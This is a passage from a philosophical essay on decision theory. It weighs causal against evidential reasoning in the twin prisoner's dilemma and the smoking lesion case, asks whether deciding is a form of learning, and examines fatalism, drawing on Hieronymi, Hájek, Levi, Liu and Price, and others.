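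These accounts explain why you should make sandwiches and shouldn't try to win yesterday's lottery, but they don't clearly support defecting against a twin. Engraving the medallion breaks its link with Captain Greybeard because your deliberation replaces the history that the inscription would otherwise have had. With a twin, your deliberation is the very thing you have in common, so it doesn't replace the link between you. Price and Weslake themselves say that problems involving agents "just like herself" are unrealistic and produce conflicting rational intuitions, so these problems aren't clear evidence for CDT.

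On Fernandes's account, whether your choice causes your twin's depends on what proper deliberation requires. If it requires you to treat your choice as unconnected with the causes you share with your twin, your choice doesn't cause your twin's. If it only requires you to leave open what you will decide, your choice might cause your twin's, and her account would then be close to EviCausalism without Price's random assignment test.

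### Signs you shouldn't act on

If it always made sense to act for the sake of a good sign, you should give up smoking to learn that you lack Fisher's gene. An evidential theorist can reply that an act isn't always the sign it appears to be. Carlsmith borrows an example from Ahmed in which you wake up with no working clock and wonder whether to run to work. People who run to work are usually late already, but many of them run because they know they are late, whereas you would run because you don't know. Your running needn't be a sign that you are late, so the correlation is no reason to walk. Carlsmith accepts that this defence fails in some versions of the smoking case, where you can't tell what is influencing you.

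The LessWrong post discusses a version in which a lesion makes people love smoking and raises their chance of fatal cancer from 1 to 99 percent. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. The author concludes that people who smoke do better on average. With those figures, this is true only if smoking raises your probability of having the lesion by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

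The author also thinks it makes no difference whether the lesion causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer, or the desire causes the cancer. That is reasonable, since smoking adds no risk in either case. But it would matter a great deal if smoking itself caused the cancer, even if exactly the same people smoked and fell ill. A list of possible worlds and how often each occurs doesn't distinguish these cases, so you need more than the list to decide whether to smoke.

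In the comments, the author denied having proposed a decision theory. A reader had described a game in which each of two players can give up 1 point to give the other 9 or 10. The author listed the four possible outcomes but said that their probabilities depend on what the players are like. That answer is reasonable for an onlooker, who can wait to see what the players do, but it doesn't help a player who has to choose.

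### Deciding to blink

*Learning can be deciding*, another online essay, uses a contrast to show that a decision can tell you what the world is like. You might study the atmosphere to find out whether it will rain in Paris at midnight, but you can find out whether you will blink in the next five seconds just by deciding to blink. However, your decision also makes you blink, whereas your forecast has no effect on the rain.

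Deciding can therefore be a way of learning, but there is good reason to think it isn't only that. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes the question of whether you *will* do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether *to* do it, which you answer with reasons for and against. She imagines neuroscientists who can control your thoughts through a chip in your brain. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you now know you will go. But to go intentionally you still have to decide to, and you will decide to because of something you think counts in favour of walking.

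A friend who knows you well might convince you that you will adopt a child before you have made up your mind. If deciding were only learning what you will do, you would then have nothing left to decide.

This matters for the twins because you know about the two choices in different ways. You know that you will cooperate because you have decided to. You infer that your twin will cooperate from how alike you are, as you might infer rain from wet umbrellas. So "only learning" is a poor description of how you relate to your own act. It describes your relation to your twin's act fairly well, unless Carlsmith can show that your decision does more than indicate what your twin does, though EDT recommends cooperating either way.

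### Predicting what you are still deciding

If deciding is a kind of learning, you should be able to start with an expectation about what you will do and then revise it. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that you can assign probabilities to your own options while you are choosing between them. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi also describes a weaker thesis, that you must regard every option as a serious possibility and so cannot be certain which one you will choose.

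Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the ban on assigning probabilities to your own choices while you deliberate. He argues that you usually have better evidence about your choice than onlookers do, so it would be odd if they could assign it a probability and you couldn't. The ban would also rule out probabilities for other events linked to your choice. Suppose he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While deciding, he could have no probability for her worrying. Likewise, if you are certain that an exact copy of you will choose as you do, you could have no probability for the copy's choice.

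In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) say they think such gaps are harmless. They imagine a detective, Marple, who was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she discovered new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to say she is still 75 percent confident, but she doesn't have a new figure yet.

Liu and Price also give a deeper reason for the gap. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast this morning, and then whether you expect to order toast this morning. You can only answer the second question by deciding about the toast, so it repeats the first. A phone that predicted your order wouldn't fill the gap, because it doesn't share responsibility for your choice. Liu and Price acknowledge that much of the dispute is about what people mean by words such as "credence" and "agent".

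James Joyce thinks that deliberators can have probabilities for their own acts, but he agrees with Levi that these play no part in justifying a choice. It would be a mistake to reason that you should do something because you are likely to do it. EDT doesn't require this reasoning, but it does use the probability that your twin cooperates given that you do, which is usually defined by dividing by the probability of your own act. Someone who denies that you have such a probability could still use EDT by treating conditional probabilities as basic.

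*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a more modest limit, which is that a free agent's choice can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random. For example, if someone always does the opposite of what you tell her she will do, you can't announce a correct prediction to her. A forecast doesn't affect a storm like this. But defying a prediction wouldn't make her choice differ from that of an exact copy who heard the same prediction.

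### Fatalism and the twin

Fatalists think that choices make no difference, because what will happen will happen whatever you do. Determinism doesn't imply this. If the past and the laws of nature settle that you will have a sandwich because you make one, it doesn't follow that you would have had one without making it. Carlsmith isn't a fatalist, since he thinks you are free to make the sandwich or not. The image of the unattached steering wheel is much closer to fatalism.

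Hieronymi separates being certain of an outcome from thinking that your decisions make no difference to it. The table uses her examples, except for the exam:

| | Depends on your decision | Doesn't depend on your decision |
|---|---|---|
| **You are certain of it** | Taking a job that you know you will accept | Dying one day |
| **You are not certain of it** | Passing an exam you haven't studied for yet | Whether a genetic condition with a 30% risk becomes a terminal illness |

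For the right-hand column, she recommends a "fatalistic attitude", which means accepting that the outcome doesn't depend on your decisions and planning around it. That attitude would be unreasonable for the left-hand column, even when you are certain what will happen.

Fatalism can also rest on a confusion about time. In his 2008 essay *Timeless Control*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers someone who thinks that the state of the world at 7:30 was already determined at 6:30, so nobody can control it at 7:00. But the earlier state leads to the later one through what happens in between, including what you decide at 7:00, and you can't work out the later state from the earlier one without also working out something exactly like those events.

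Schwarz exposes another confusion with a bet that everything is just as it actually is. On one reading, you can't lose, because that claim is true whatever happens. On another, you are betting on one particular history in every detail, and that history would not have occurred if you had done anything differently. "What will be will be" is trivially true, like the claim on the first reading, but it doesn't follow that this particular future would have come about whatever you did.

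A causal theorist is fatalistic about her twin's choice but not about her own. She thinks her twin will cooperate whatever she does, or defect whatever she does, and she chooses on that basis. Carlsmith thinks being fatalistic about his copy's choice is as mistaken as being fatalistic about his own.

Determinism doesn't settle which of them is right. If two strangers in a deterministic universe reason in unrelated ways, the past determines both choices, but neither choice is evidence about the other, and neither stranger has any control over the other. If twins live in a universe where some events happen by chance, their choices could still match nine times in ten, and EDT would still recommend cooperating.

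Determinism guarantees that working exact copies match, but a guaranteed match is not influence, as with the engineer's two machines. A causal theorist can therefore accept determinism and defect. But she can't defend defecting just by pointing out that the past has settled what her twin will do, because it has also settled what she will do, and she still has to decide.
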